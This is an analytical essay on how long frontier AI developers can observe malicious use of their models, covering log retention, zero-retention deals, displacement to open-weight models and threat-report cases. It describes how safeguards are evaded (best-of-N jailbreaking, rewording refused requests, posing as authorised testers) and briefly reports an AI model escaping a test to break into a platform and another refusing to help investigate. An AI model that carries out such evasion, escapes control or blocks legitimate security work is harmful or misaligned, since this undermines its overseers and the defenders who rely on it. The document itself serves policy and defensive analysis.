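# How long frontier AI developers will be able to see malicious use of AI

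## What developers can see of malicious use, and how a share of it is defined

Malicious use of AI, or misuse for short, is the deliberate use of an AI model to do harm, such as defrauding people, breaking into computer networks, spreading covert propaganda or working towards a weapon. Frontier developers are the companies best placed to notice it. These companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable models and serve them from their own systems. They can read, store or refuse any request that reaches those systems, and they can close the account that sent it. How much of the world's misuse they can see and act on depends on which models offenders choose and where those models run.

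A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and sells access through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, counts a release as open if the weights are published, even if the training data and code stay private. It also points out that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can recall the copies of an open one.

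### Five routes to a model

The most direct route to misuse is through the developer's own app or API, where the developer holds the logs. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default. These can include prompts, responses and the output of classifiers, the automated filters that score text for signs of harm. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a period of 55 days for its Gemini API. Anthropic deletes API traffic within 30 days unless it is flagged. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Its investigators can therefore look back much further through an API customer's flagged traffic than through traffic the filters missed, which is available for only about a month.

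Many businesses reach the same closed models through a cloud platform, in which case the cloud company usually holds the logs. On Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud arm AWS, how long AWS keeps traffic depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days. The same limit applies to all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which belong to Anthropic's most capable generally available line. AWS does the reviewing and passes none of the content to the developer. Bedrock retains nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's stricter rules don't cover, according to AWS's *Data retention*. These terms also change quickly. In June 2026, AWS still required Fable 5 customers to share their data with Anthropic.

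Other cloud providers divide the monitoring differently. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own Azure platform, does not share the prompts with OpenAI, and has its own employees review samples that look abusive. Claude on the same platform runs on machines that Anthropic manages, according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site. Google's cloud service keeps logs of all traffic to the strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models for up to 30 days, but it is unclear whether Anthropic can see the traffic to its own models. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says customers must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained data stays in Google's cloud.

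This route also includes resellers, which pass on their customers' requests under their own accounts. The developer sees the reseller and has to guess who is behind it. Some offenders want to be hidden in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes propagandists who reached Claude through third-party services that masked their addresses, and other offenders who used stolen or resold access.

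A third route, for someone who wants an open-weight model but lacks the hardware, is to pay an inference host, a company that runs such models for customers. The host could log as much as any frontier developer does, but it may not. AWS, which hosts both open-weight and closed models, exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the retention that it applies to OpenAI's closed ones. Other hosts may log more. The logs belong to the host, not to the developer of the model.

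The fourth route is a foreign developer's API. Z.AI, for instance, can see misuse of its own service, just as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google learn of that misuse only if the foreign company tells them, and which records it keeps depends on its policies and national law.

Self-hosting, the fifth route, leaves no provider with a log, because the user downloads the weights and runs them on hardware he owns or rents. Tse and colleagues write that the developer who released the model cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to a source. The developer also cannot count on its safeguards staying in place. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models that people had retrained for harmful tasks or to switch off safeguards.

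### What privacy agreements remove

Even on a developer's own API, investigators cannot review some traffic afterward. Under a zero data retention agreement, which a business has to apply for, the developer keeps neither the prompt nor the response after processing a request. Filters still check each request as it passes, but the developer cannot compare one request with another. OpenAI makes an exception for images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it retains for manual review regardless of the agreement.

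That loss matters because much serious misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. Anthropic cites "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns likewise show up only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports a simpler example from an OpenAI manager, in which a user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

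In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew zero data retention from its most capable models and began keeping their traffic for 30 days on every platform. The company expected customers to dislike the rule and saw a risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not follow, and in August it announced a different design in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Under this system, called Private Safety Processing, the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems look for patterns across interactions, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.

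Anthropic then moved some way towards the same position. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and sends flags to the customer's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can have zero retention on the Fable models after all. Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms this for the newest, Fable 5.2. On Bedrock, the exemption lasts until the end of 2026.

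Both designs restore the ability to search for patterns over time, which zero retention had removed. They work well for a bank with a rogue employee or a leaked key, but much less well when the customer is dishonest, since under Anthropic's version the person who receives the flag could be the offender. The damage is limited because customers need approval for these terms, and because OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw them for particular customers and models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read flagged content.

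### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists six steps in the company's handling of misuse: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The first signal may come from a classifier, the enforcement team or outside the company. By default, no Anthropic employee can read a retained business conversation. If a conversation is flagged, a small set of approved reviewers can get access to it, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. They ban the accounts, use what they found to improve the classifiers, and warn governments, other companies or the public where they see reason to.

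One of Anthropic's published cases began with a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation. Anthropic investigated internally and found a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, Central African Republic, who was turning pro-Russian talking points into scripts and posts for a local radio station. It removed the account and built automated detections for similar behaviour. In another case, Anthropic banned suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it, and contacted the authorities, industry partners and victims.

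Other developers take similar steps. Google may first email the customer and temporarily limit use, and it closes accounts only for serious violations. After finding Russian-speaking users working on malicious software, OpenAI disabled their accounts and gave industry partners the indicators, which are technical traces that others might use to recognise the same group.

Even when the process works, a developer sees only part of the malicious use. Anthropic can observe a propaganda operation while its operators are still building it, but not once the content is live, so it has to rely on outside research to learn whether anyone read it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different AI models at different points in an operation, in which case each provider sees only part of it.

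### Observable share and detected share

The observable share is the fraction of AI misuse that passes through the systems of the major frontier developers, whether or not they notice it. The detected share is the fraction they notice. If a fraudster writes a scam message with ChatGPT and OpenAI doesn't notice, the message counts only towards the observable share. A zero-retention agreement lowers the detected share but not the observable share, while moving to self-hosting can lower both.

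Under a strict definition, malicious use on a cloud platform counts as observable only if the developer runs the model itself or receives logs or alerts from the host. This includes use of Claude on Azure but excludes use of OpenAI's models there, although Microsoft may be monitoring them closely. A looser definition that counted everything a cloud company could see would give a higher share.

Since different kinds of misuse favour different routes, the observable share is a weighted sum:

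observable share = Σ wᵢ × fᵢ

Here i runs over the types of misuse, fᵢ is the fraction of type i that takes place on the major developers' systems, and wᵢ is the weight of that type. The weights add up to 1. The detected share is the same sum, with each term also multiplied by the fraction of those acts that the developers notice.

The share can depend as much on how incidents are weighted as on the facts. Suppose there are 900 scams and 100 serious intrusions into computer networks, 40% of the scams and 70% of the intrusions run on the major developers' APIs, and one intrusion does as much harm as 50 scams.

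| | Scams | Serious intrusions | Total | Observable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of acts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | |
| of which on major APIs | 360 | 70 | 430 | 43% |
| Harm, in units of one scam | 900 | 5,000 | 5,900 | |
| of which on major APIs | 360 | 3,500 | 3,860 | about 65% |

By count, scams get 90% of the weight and intrusions 10%, and the observable share is 43%. By harm, intrusions get about 85% of the weight, and the observable share rises to about 65%. This second figure is the harm-weighted share. The offenders are the same in both calculations, and only the weights differ. If an intrusion did only ten times as much harm as a scam, the harm-weighted share would be 56%.

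The two measures can also diverge over time. Suppose half of the scammers who use the major APIs switch to models on their own computers, while the intruders do not switch. The share by count drops from 43% to 25%, but the harm-weighted share drops only from 65% to 62%. Someone who warns that developers are losing sight of malicious use and someone who replies that they still see most of the harm could then both be right.

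The share that developers detect is smaller still, because they don't notice all the malicious use on their systems. If they noticed one in ten of the scams and half of the intrusions there, the detected share would be about 7% by count and 30% by harm.

### The missing total

Nobody can put real numbers into the formula, because nobody has counted how much AI misuse there is. Developers publish figures for enforcement on their own platforms, but the two Anthropic figures below come without a total for all misuse to divide them by. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. This includes accounts banned for reasons other than malicious use, such as breaking the company's rules on which countries it serves. Some of the bans were mistakes, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them after 398,000 users appealed. Anthropic's *What we learned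 mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity over twelve months, and it includes only cases with enough detail to analyse.

Victims' reports do not provide the missing total. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, from June 2026, cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement, and adds that many incidents are never investigated deeply enough to establish whether AI played a part. According to an article in Lawfare, the US government also has no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods. Other ways of seeing misuse do not yield a total either.

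Any figure for the observable share is therefore inferred from indirect evidence: what open-weight models can do, what they cost to run, and which models ordinary users and known offenders choose. The evidence from known offenders needs particular care, because offenders who use a monitored system are much more likely to be identified than those who run a model at home.

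## The view that visibility is ending soon

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude Code, its coding tool, to attack about 30 companies and government agencies with little human involvement. Just Security points out that Anthropic could discover and stop them only because they used a closed model. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicts that the vast majority of AI-enabled attacks won't be so visible. On this view, the major developers could lose sight of most misuse within a few years.

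*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, which Jan Wehner wrote for IAPS's *The Attack Surface* (2026), a newsletter of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains how that could happen. Wehner deals only with cyberattacks. He regards the developers' logs as the clearest source of information on how attackers use AI, and he expects attackers to move away from APIs if any one of these conditions holds:

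- open-weight models become roughly as cost-effective as closed ones;
- safeguards against misuse become too restrictive to run attacks;
- most attacks don't need frontier abilities.

### Cheap enough and good enough

An open-weight model can be as cost-effective as a closed one without being as capable. Wehner notes that an attacker can make up for a weaker model by running it for longer or by building a specialised scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Suppose a closed model costs $10 per attempt to break into a certain kind of system and succeeds half the time, while an open-weight model costs $3 per attempt and succeeds a fifth of the time. If attempts are independent, the average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of working, which is $20 for the closed model and $15 for the open-weight one.

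Retrying works in hacking because the attacker can usually tell whether he got in. It works less well if failed attempts alert the victim, and not at all if the model has no chance of succeeding. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3, Z.AI's flagship open-weight model, 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. It never completed the other ten, so an attacker with a similar target can't count on retries.

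*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag between open and closed models at four to seven months for cyber tasks. That lag matters much less for crimes that don't need frontier abilities, because once open-weight models can do what a crime requires, closed models can pull further ahead without becoming much more useful to the people who commit it.

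Tom Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that AI models can already automate ordinary hacking out of their developers' sight. His main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies, and whose working files OALABS Research obtained. The man gave vague, unskilled instructions, and the models did the rest, from finding weaknesses to writing the code that exploited them. Uren says the man could now get the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6, running on his own hardware.

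That last step is a judgement, since Uren cites no test that repeated the attacks with Qwen. The hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. Uren also accepts that attackers can't simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, and says that the gains so far go to expert users, which the man in Addis Ababa was not.

### How better safeguards can reduce visibility

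A developer that refuses more requests and closes more accounts makes its model less useful to offenders. Some give up, while others move to another model or provider (displacement), and the developer no longer sees what they do. Wehner cites Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released with guardrails so strict that attackers will probably find it hard to use.

Suppose 100 offenders use a closed model, and the developer tightens its filters until 60 of them can no longer misuse it. If 20 give up and 40 switch to open-weight models, misuse falls by a fifth, but the share of offenders the developer can see falls from 100% to 50%, because only 40 of the remaining 80 still use its model. If all 60 switch, the filters have prevented no misuse, though they may have left the offenders with a weaker tool. The developer could keep more offenders in view by refusing fewer requests and monitoring them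 quietly, but it would then be helping them.

Some evidence of displacement comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It found a Chinese-speaking hacker who relied on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for automated attacks. OpenAI had refused requests and disabled an account that it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 infers that such controls probably pushed the hacker towards the most permissive model. The hacker used DeepSeek through its developer's own API, and so moved out of the American companies' view without self-hosting a model. Kang Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that attacks with Chinese models are harder to trace and stop because the models' developers don't report criminal use.

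The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 sees a similar preference among hackers linked to the Chinese state. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, TeamT5 finds that these hackers want Western models but have to work harder to get around the guardrails on them. They also like DeepSeek's low cost. TeamT5 has recorded no incident involving the more powerful Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for them. All three of Wehner's conditions may apply here, so it's hard to tell how much the guardrails contribute. Anthropic also blocks Chinese-controlled companies, which gives hackers in China another reason to use other models.

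Other offenders have had little trouble with safeguards, so they had no need to leave. In more than 1,000 sessions, the hacker in Addis Ababa triggered one policy warning from GPT-5.2 and nine from Opus 4.5. Each time, he reworded the request and stressed that he had permission to test the system, which Uren reports always worked. One group TeamT5 follows got Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese company's network by posing as an engineer running security tests. A developer that refused such requests would also turn away many real security testers, because their requests look the same.

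Strict safeguards already drive away some legitimate users. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cisco's security research group, Talos, reports that Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 after its usual cloud model refused to help investigate. Withholding a model can also push legitimate users elsewhere. ORF Middle East, a think tank, says that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models, and suggests that most countries and businesses may have to build their defences on open ones.

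### An open model as the emergency

Attackers who use a closed model leave a record, even if the model never refuses them. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that this record was a large part of what deterred attackers. They could open fake accounts and talk the model into helping, but investigators who later caught up with them would find their methods and targets in the logs. Saxe compares this to hiding in a panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard can watch any inmate at any time.

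Saxe thinks Z.AI's release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 removed that cost. He describes it as the first open-weight model that many users considered able to carry out long tasks on its own. It runs on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips and will need less hardware as people publish compressed versions. He thinks retraining it to accept any request "should be trivial". He predicts that attackers who don't want to run open-weight models themselves will buy access to them on a black market, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords.

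Saxe therefore thinks the authorities are worrying about the wrong model. Their concern is Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws led to tight limits on who could use it. Staff monitor its servers for misuse around the clock, but most defenders can't use it, while attackers can run a nearly as capable model unobserved. Saxe wants defenders to get the strongest models even if some attackers get them too. Uren also puts defence first. He wants governments to prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos on their desk, and he calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

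Government tests support much of what Saxe says about the model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 about as capable in cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

Saxe's claim that logging held attackers back has less support. He infers it from how little they had used AI agents, but they may have lacked the skill. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's limits. In the same article, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint says that much of the AI-written malware found in real attacks isn't very good, and that attackers aren't yet as skilled at using AI on a large scale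 as they want to be. If he is right, escaping the logs will help many of them only a little for now. Logging also didn't deter the hacker in Addis Ababa, who carelessly edited his CV on a hacked server from which he was launching attacks.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer that finds people misusing its closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model, and the change reaches every user because every request goes through its servers. A downloaded weight file works without any contact with the developer. If the developer deletes the original page, existing copies keep working and anyone who has one can post it again. Releasing a safer version doesn't replace those copies either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that current rules for governing AI can't deal with the risks that follow.

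A developer can choose when to publish a model's weights but cannot reverse the decision afterward. In August 2026, Z.AI said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Each open-weight release can therefore add to what offenders can do unobserved, and the developer cannot undo this later. The share of malicious use that developers can see could still recover, because a much better closed model might draw offenders back, and an old open-weight model becomes less useful for hacking as defenders fix the flaws it can find.

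*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the well-known forecast *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, for overlooking open models. The forecast describes closed models that become dangerous in early 2028. The post argues that if open models lag by a year, the public will have the same abilities by early 2029, often with no guardrails.

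The objection also applies to AI companies' plans. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei relies on training Claude to refuse dangerous requests, on classifiers that check its answers, and on the company's power to block users. Someone with a model's weights can retrain it, run it without the classifiers, and use it without an account the company could block.

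One reply is that governments and companies will have closed models powerful enough to neutralise any threat from open ones. But they would first have to find the people running dangerous models, which could mean monitoring private computers around the world. Amodei's essay itself urges caution about government surveillance.

The essay did not discuss open models, but in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei accepted that open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones, for much the same reasons. He opposes a ban and proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He says the tests would have to be global and include China. Such tests could stop a dangerous release, but they would not help developers see how people use models that have already been released.

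### Where the conditions hold

GLM-5.3 was an early test of the alarm. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that the model reached the level of ability that made Mythos seem so dangerous in April. More than a month after Z.AI released the weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. By the end of October, after a wave of serious software flaws came to light, he largely stood by that view but was nervous about it. He cites an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal Firefox users' files when they visited it. A real attacker would still have to plant the page and get people to open it.

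Lambert's observation is about harm and provides little evidence about visibility. Attackers may have stayed on monitored models, or used GLM-5.3 in thefts that nobody has connected with AI. Wehner, Saxe and Uren also don't estimate how many attackers have left the major APIs or when most will have left, so the claim that this will take only a few years is a judgement.

Wehner's claim that any one condition is enough also needs qualifying. An offender will switch to another model only if it can do the job and he has a reason to prefer it. Strict safeguards give him a reason, but if no other model is good enough, he may have to work without AI. If his crime doesn't need frontier abilities, he has alternatives, but he may stay with a closed model because it is convenient and rarely refuses him.

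People who make sexual-abuse imagery have both an alternative to closed models and a reason to switch. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that these offenders prefer open models. Fraudsters also have alternatives, since GLM-5.2 can write phishing emails and fraud scripts, but they may have less reason to switch. A request for a polite message from a bank looks like ordinary office work, so a closed model will often comply.

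Hackers with difficult targets, by contrast, face the strictest safeguards on the strongest closed models, but Irregular's tests suggest that open models would often fail at the job. Biological weapons may be a similar case. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison, so someone whom those models refuse can try GLM-5.2 instead. But the number of blocked questions doesn't show whether the answers would help enough to make a weapon.

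## The view that the most serious misuse will stay on monitored models

A hacker with a difficult target may put up with monitoring if the monitored model gives him a much better chance of getting in. On this view, developers may lose sight of petty fraud and routine hacking, but the offenders who could do the most damage will keep using the best closed models. Wehner expects attackers to leave monitored models, but concedes in *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* that they may stay on APIs, at least for some tasks, if closed models are clearly more capable. The share of misuse that developers can see could then fall a long way by number of cases but stay high when cases are weighted by harm.

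### The offender's choice

Suppose an offender can commit the same crime with a closed model or with an open-weight model that he hosts himself. If he weighs costs against benefits, he stays with the closed model when

Δp × G > C + L

Here Δp is how much the closed model adds to his chance of success, G is what he gains if he succeeds, and C is the extra price of the closed model. L is his expected loss from detection, which is the chance that the developer catches him times what he would lose if caught.

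A hypothetical data thief stands to gain $100,000. Compared with an open-weight model, the closed model raises his chance of success by 10 percentage points, costs $2,000 more and exposes him to an expected loss of $6,000 from being detected. The higher chance of success is worth $10,000 and the costs total $8,000, so he uses the closed model. He would switch if a better open-weight model cut the advantage below 8 points. An advantage of 5 points, for example, would be worth only $5,000.

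| | Added chance of success | Gain | Value of the added chance | Extra price | Expected detection loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10 points | $100,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | Stays |
| Better open-weight model | 5 points | $100,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | Leaves |
| The same, with a larger prize | 5 points | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | Stays |
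| The same, with a stolen account | 5 points | $100,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $2,000 | Stays |

The argument applies to serious misuse in particular because the prize is larger. For $1 million, the thief would stay on the closed model even if it added only 1 point. Petty offenders would therefore leave first, and ambitious ones would stay until open-weight models came much closer to closed ones.

This assumes that the detection loss stays the same as the prize grows, but it may grow too, because an offender whose account the developer closes halfway through an attack can also lose the prize. Suppose he would succeed 30% of the time with the closed model and 20% with the open-weight one, but the developer stops one in five attacks that use the closed model. His chance with the closed model drops to 24%, and its advantage falls from 10 points to 4. If the developer stops one in three, the advantage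 disappears, and no prize is large enough to make the closed model the better choice. He might still finish the attack with an open-weight model after the ban, which would reduce this effect. Refusals also reduce the closed model's advantage, because an offender benefits only from what the model will do for him.

Few offenders will make this calculation, and some aren't after money. An intelligence service wants documents, and its officers run little risk of arrest in their own country, but if they are detected, they can lose their tools and have their targets revealed.

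### Four groups that used Claude

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases show that some offenders with a lot to gain, and other models to choose from, accepted the risk of using a monitored one. They can't show what fraction of serious offenders stay on monitored models, because Anthropic chose cases that were notable rather than typical and, as in its earlier study of 832 accounts, included only people it caught.

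One was a Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for groups it catches abusing AI). Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI at every stage. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Human operators stepped in mainly to refine these workflows. The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including the complete development kit for a drone's vision system.

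A state intelligence service can afford the hardware for an open-weight model, and it has good reason to hide its targets from an American company that shares intelligence with governments. This group used Claude anyway, which is some of the best evidence for the view. Its use of Claude also led Anthropic to publish its malware's names and technical traces that defenders can search for.

The suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters had large sums at stake. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another attack, an affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Working this fast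 makes an attack more likely to succeed and lets one person handle more victims.

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably in Changsha, including at least two undergraduates. They targeted about 50 organisations and had Claude look for software flaws around the clock. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a month. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, and Chinese developers publish some of the best open-weight models, so the group had easier options than Claude. Using Claude also exposed them to Anthropic, which worked out what two of them were studying and that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company.

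The most direct sign of demand for the best models comes from GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had earlier stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The hacker then got one AI vendor's automated testing system to reveal its access keys, and attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The hacker tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed. Someone satisfied with open-weight models is unlikely to have made this effort, although the hacker might also have been able to resell access to an unreleased model for a lot of money.

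The attacks were less advanced than this demand suggests. Riley (2026) points out in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* that none of the intrusions relied on a novel technique, and that the attackers exploited stolen passwords and unpatched devices throughout. Claude mostly supplied labour. If that is all an attacker needs, an open-weight model could soon supply it too, and the closed model's advantage would shrink.

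The timing also matters. GLM-5.2 came out only in June 2026, so some of these groups probably chose Claude when the alternatives were worse.

Google saw a similar reliance on commercial models in the preceding months. According to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), offenders struggled to develop their own models and relied on mature ones such as Gemini. The report's example is Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit whose sellers advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI that protected users' privacy. It actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts behind it. The sellers evidently saw demand for an unmonitored model but found it easier to resell a monitored one. But developing a model is much harder than downloading one, so their choice is weak evidence of what offenders will do now that better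 open-weight models are available.

### Stolen keys and resold accounts

Offenders can also stay on a closed model while hiding who they are. An API key is a password that identifies which customer to bill, and anyone who holds it can use the model in that customer's name. Requests sent with a stolen key still go through the developer's servers and classifiers, but the name, payment details and history on the account belong to the business whose key was stolen. Offenders who buy resold access are also hidden behind the reseller's account.

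Stolen access lowers both of the offender's costs. Someone else pays for the model, and investigators who notice the misuse will first find the owner of the key. In the table, stolen access cuts the offender's costs from $8,000 to $2,000, so he stays on the closed model when its advantage falls to 5 points instead of leaving. Stolen accounts could therefore keep offenders on closed models even after open-weight ones have nearly caught up.

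Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who worked entirely on stolen keys for a month. The hacktivist attacked 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14. ShinyHunters affiliates used a key taken from one victim for about three weeks while attacking others. In a third case, a reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had the model draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research.

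In the May edition of its tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that state-backed hackers and criminals now seek anonymous, high-volume access to premium models, using services that pool accounts and automate sign-ups. This seems to be strong evidence that they prefer closed models, although price may be part of the attraction, since some of them get the access almost free by abusing trial offers.

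Misuse through stolen or resold accounts counts fully towards the observable share, since it runs on the developer's systems. It probably lowers the detected share, because an offender's requests are mixed in with a real customer's traffic. It also makes enforcement harder, because blocking a stolen key cuts off the customer who owns it, while the offender moves on to another key.

The problem is worse when the account has a zero data retention agreement. Anthropic found a platform that let life-science researchers use Claude in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide what the researchers were asking, and some of them had ties to military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

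Still, offenders often give themselves away in what they ask. Anthropic traced the hacktivist's campaign to a single person even though all the keys belonged to others. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and disguised their location, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. People who want useful help have to explain what they are working on, which gives investigators evidence even when the account name is false.

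A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole their Anthropic logins to resell. An offender who bought from this group would have believed he was using Claude, but Anthropic couldn't have seen his requests.

### Operations that combined several models

The inequality assumes that an offender uses a single model for the whole operation, but several of the offenders in Anthropic's report used Claude for one part and a different model for another. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to design and program a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on the agency's premises with local models. Anthropic's ban interrupted the design work but did not affect the surveillance.

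Two weapons cases followed a similar pattern. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. A team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write code for a swarm of attack drones, in which a small onboard language model could choose targets. In all three cases, Anthropic could see offenders building a system but would not have seen them using it. If the harm comes from using the system, counting the operation as fully observable overstates what the developer can do about it.

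Anthropic doesn't name the local models, and it doesn't say that any of the four hacking groups ran one. GTG-50020's attack software sent its requests through a "local model gateway", but the gateway could have passed them to a commercial service. Anthropic usually learns of a second model only if an offender mentions it to Claude or connects the two, so offenders may combine models more often than these cases show.

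An offender can also divide the work among several AI companies or move from one to another, but can remain in view if the companies monitor their models and cooperate. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. It used one other provider's model to suggest replies for its human workers and another to make profile pictures. Anthropic passed its findings to the other providers. In a Kenyan propaganda case, OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about an offender who kept returning to OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic then found the operation on Claude as well.

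Some people who chose Chinese models were using Claude without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek did the same with some of its users' requests. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the forwarding let Anthropic see surveillance footage of a tracked individual, which a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military had uploaded. Anthropic can observe misuse forwarded in this way, although the user thinks American companies can't see it. But this source of information is unlikely to last, because Anthropic is trying to stop the forwarding.

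### No hacking found on the strongest models

Every cyber case in Anthropic's report involved the Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. Across the seven types of misuse in the report, the only case involving the stronger models was one of illicit distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers without permission.

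One explanation is that the safeguards worked. Anthropic says they greatly reduce how much these models can help a hacker, and Z.AI's experience supports this. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.AI tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after finding that the safeguards spoiled the results.

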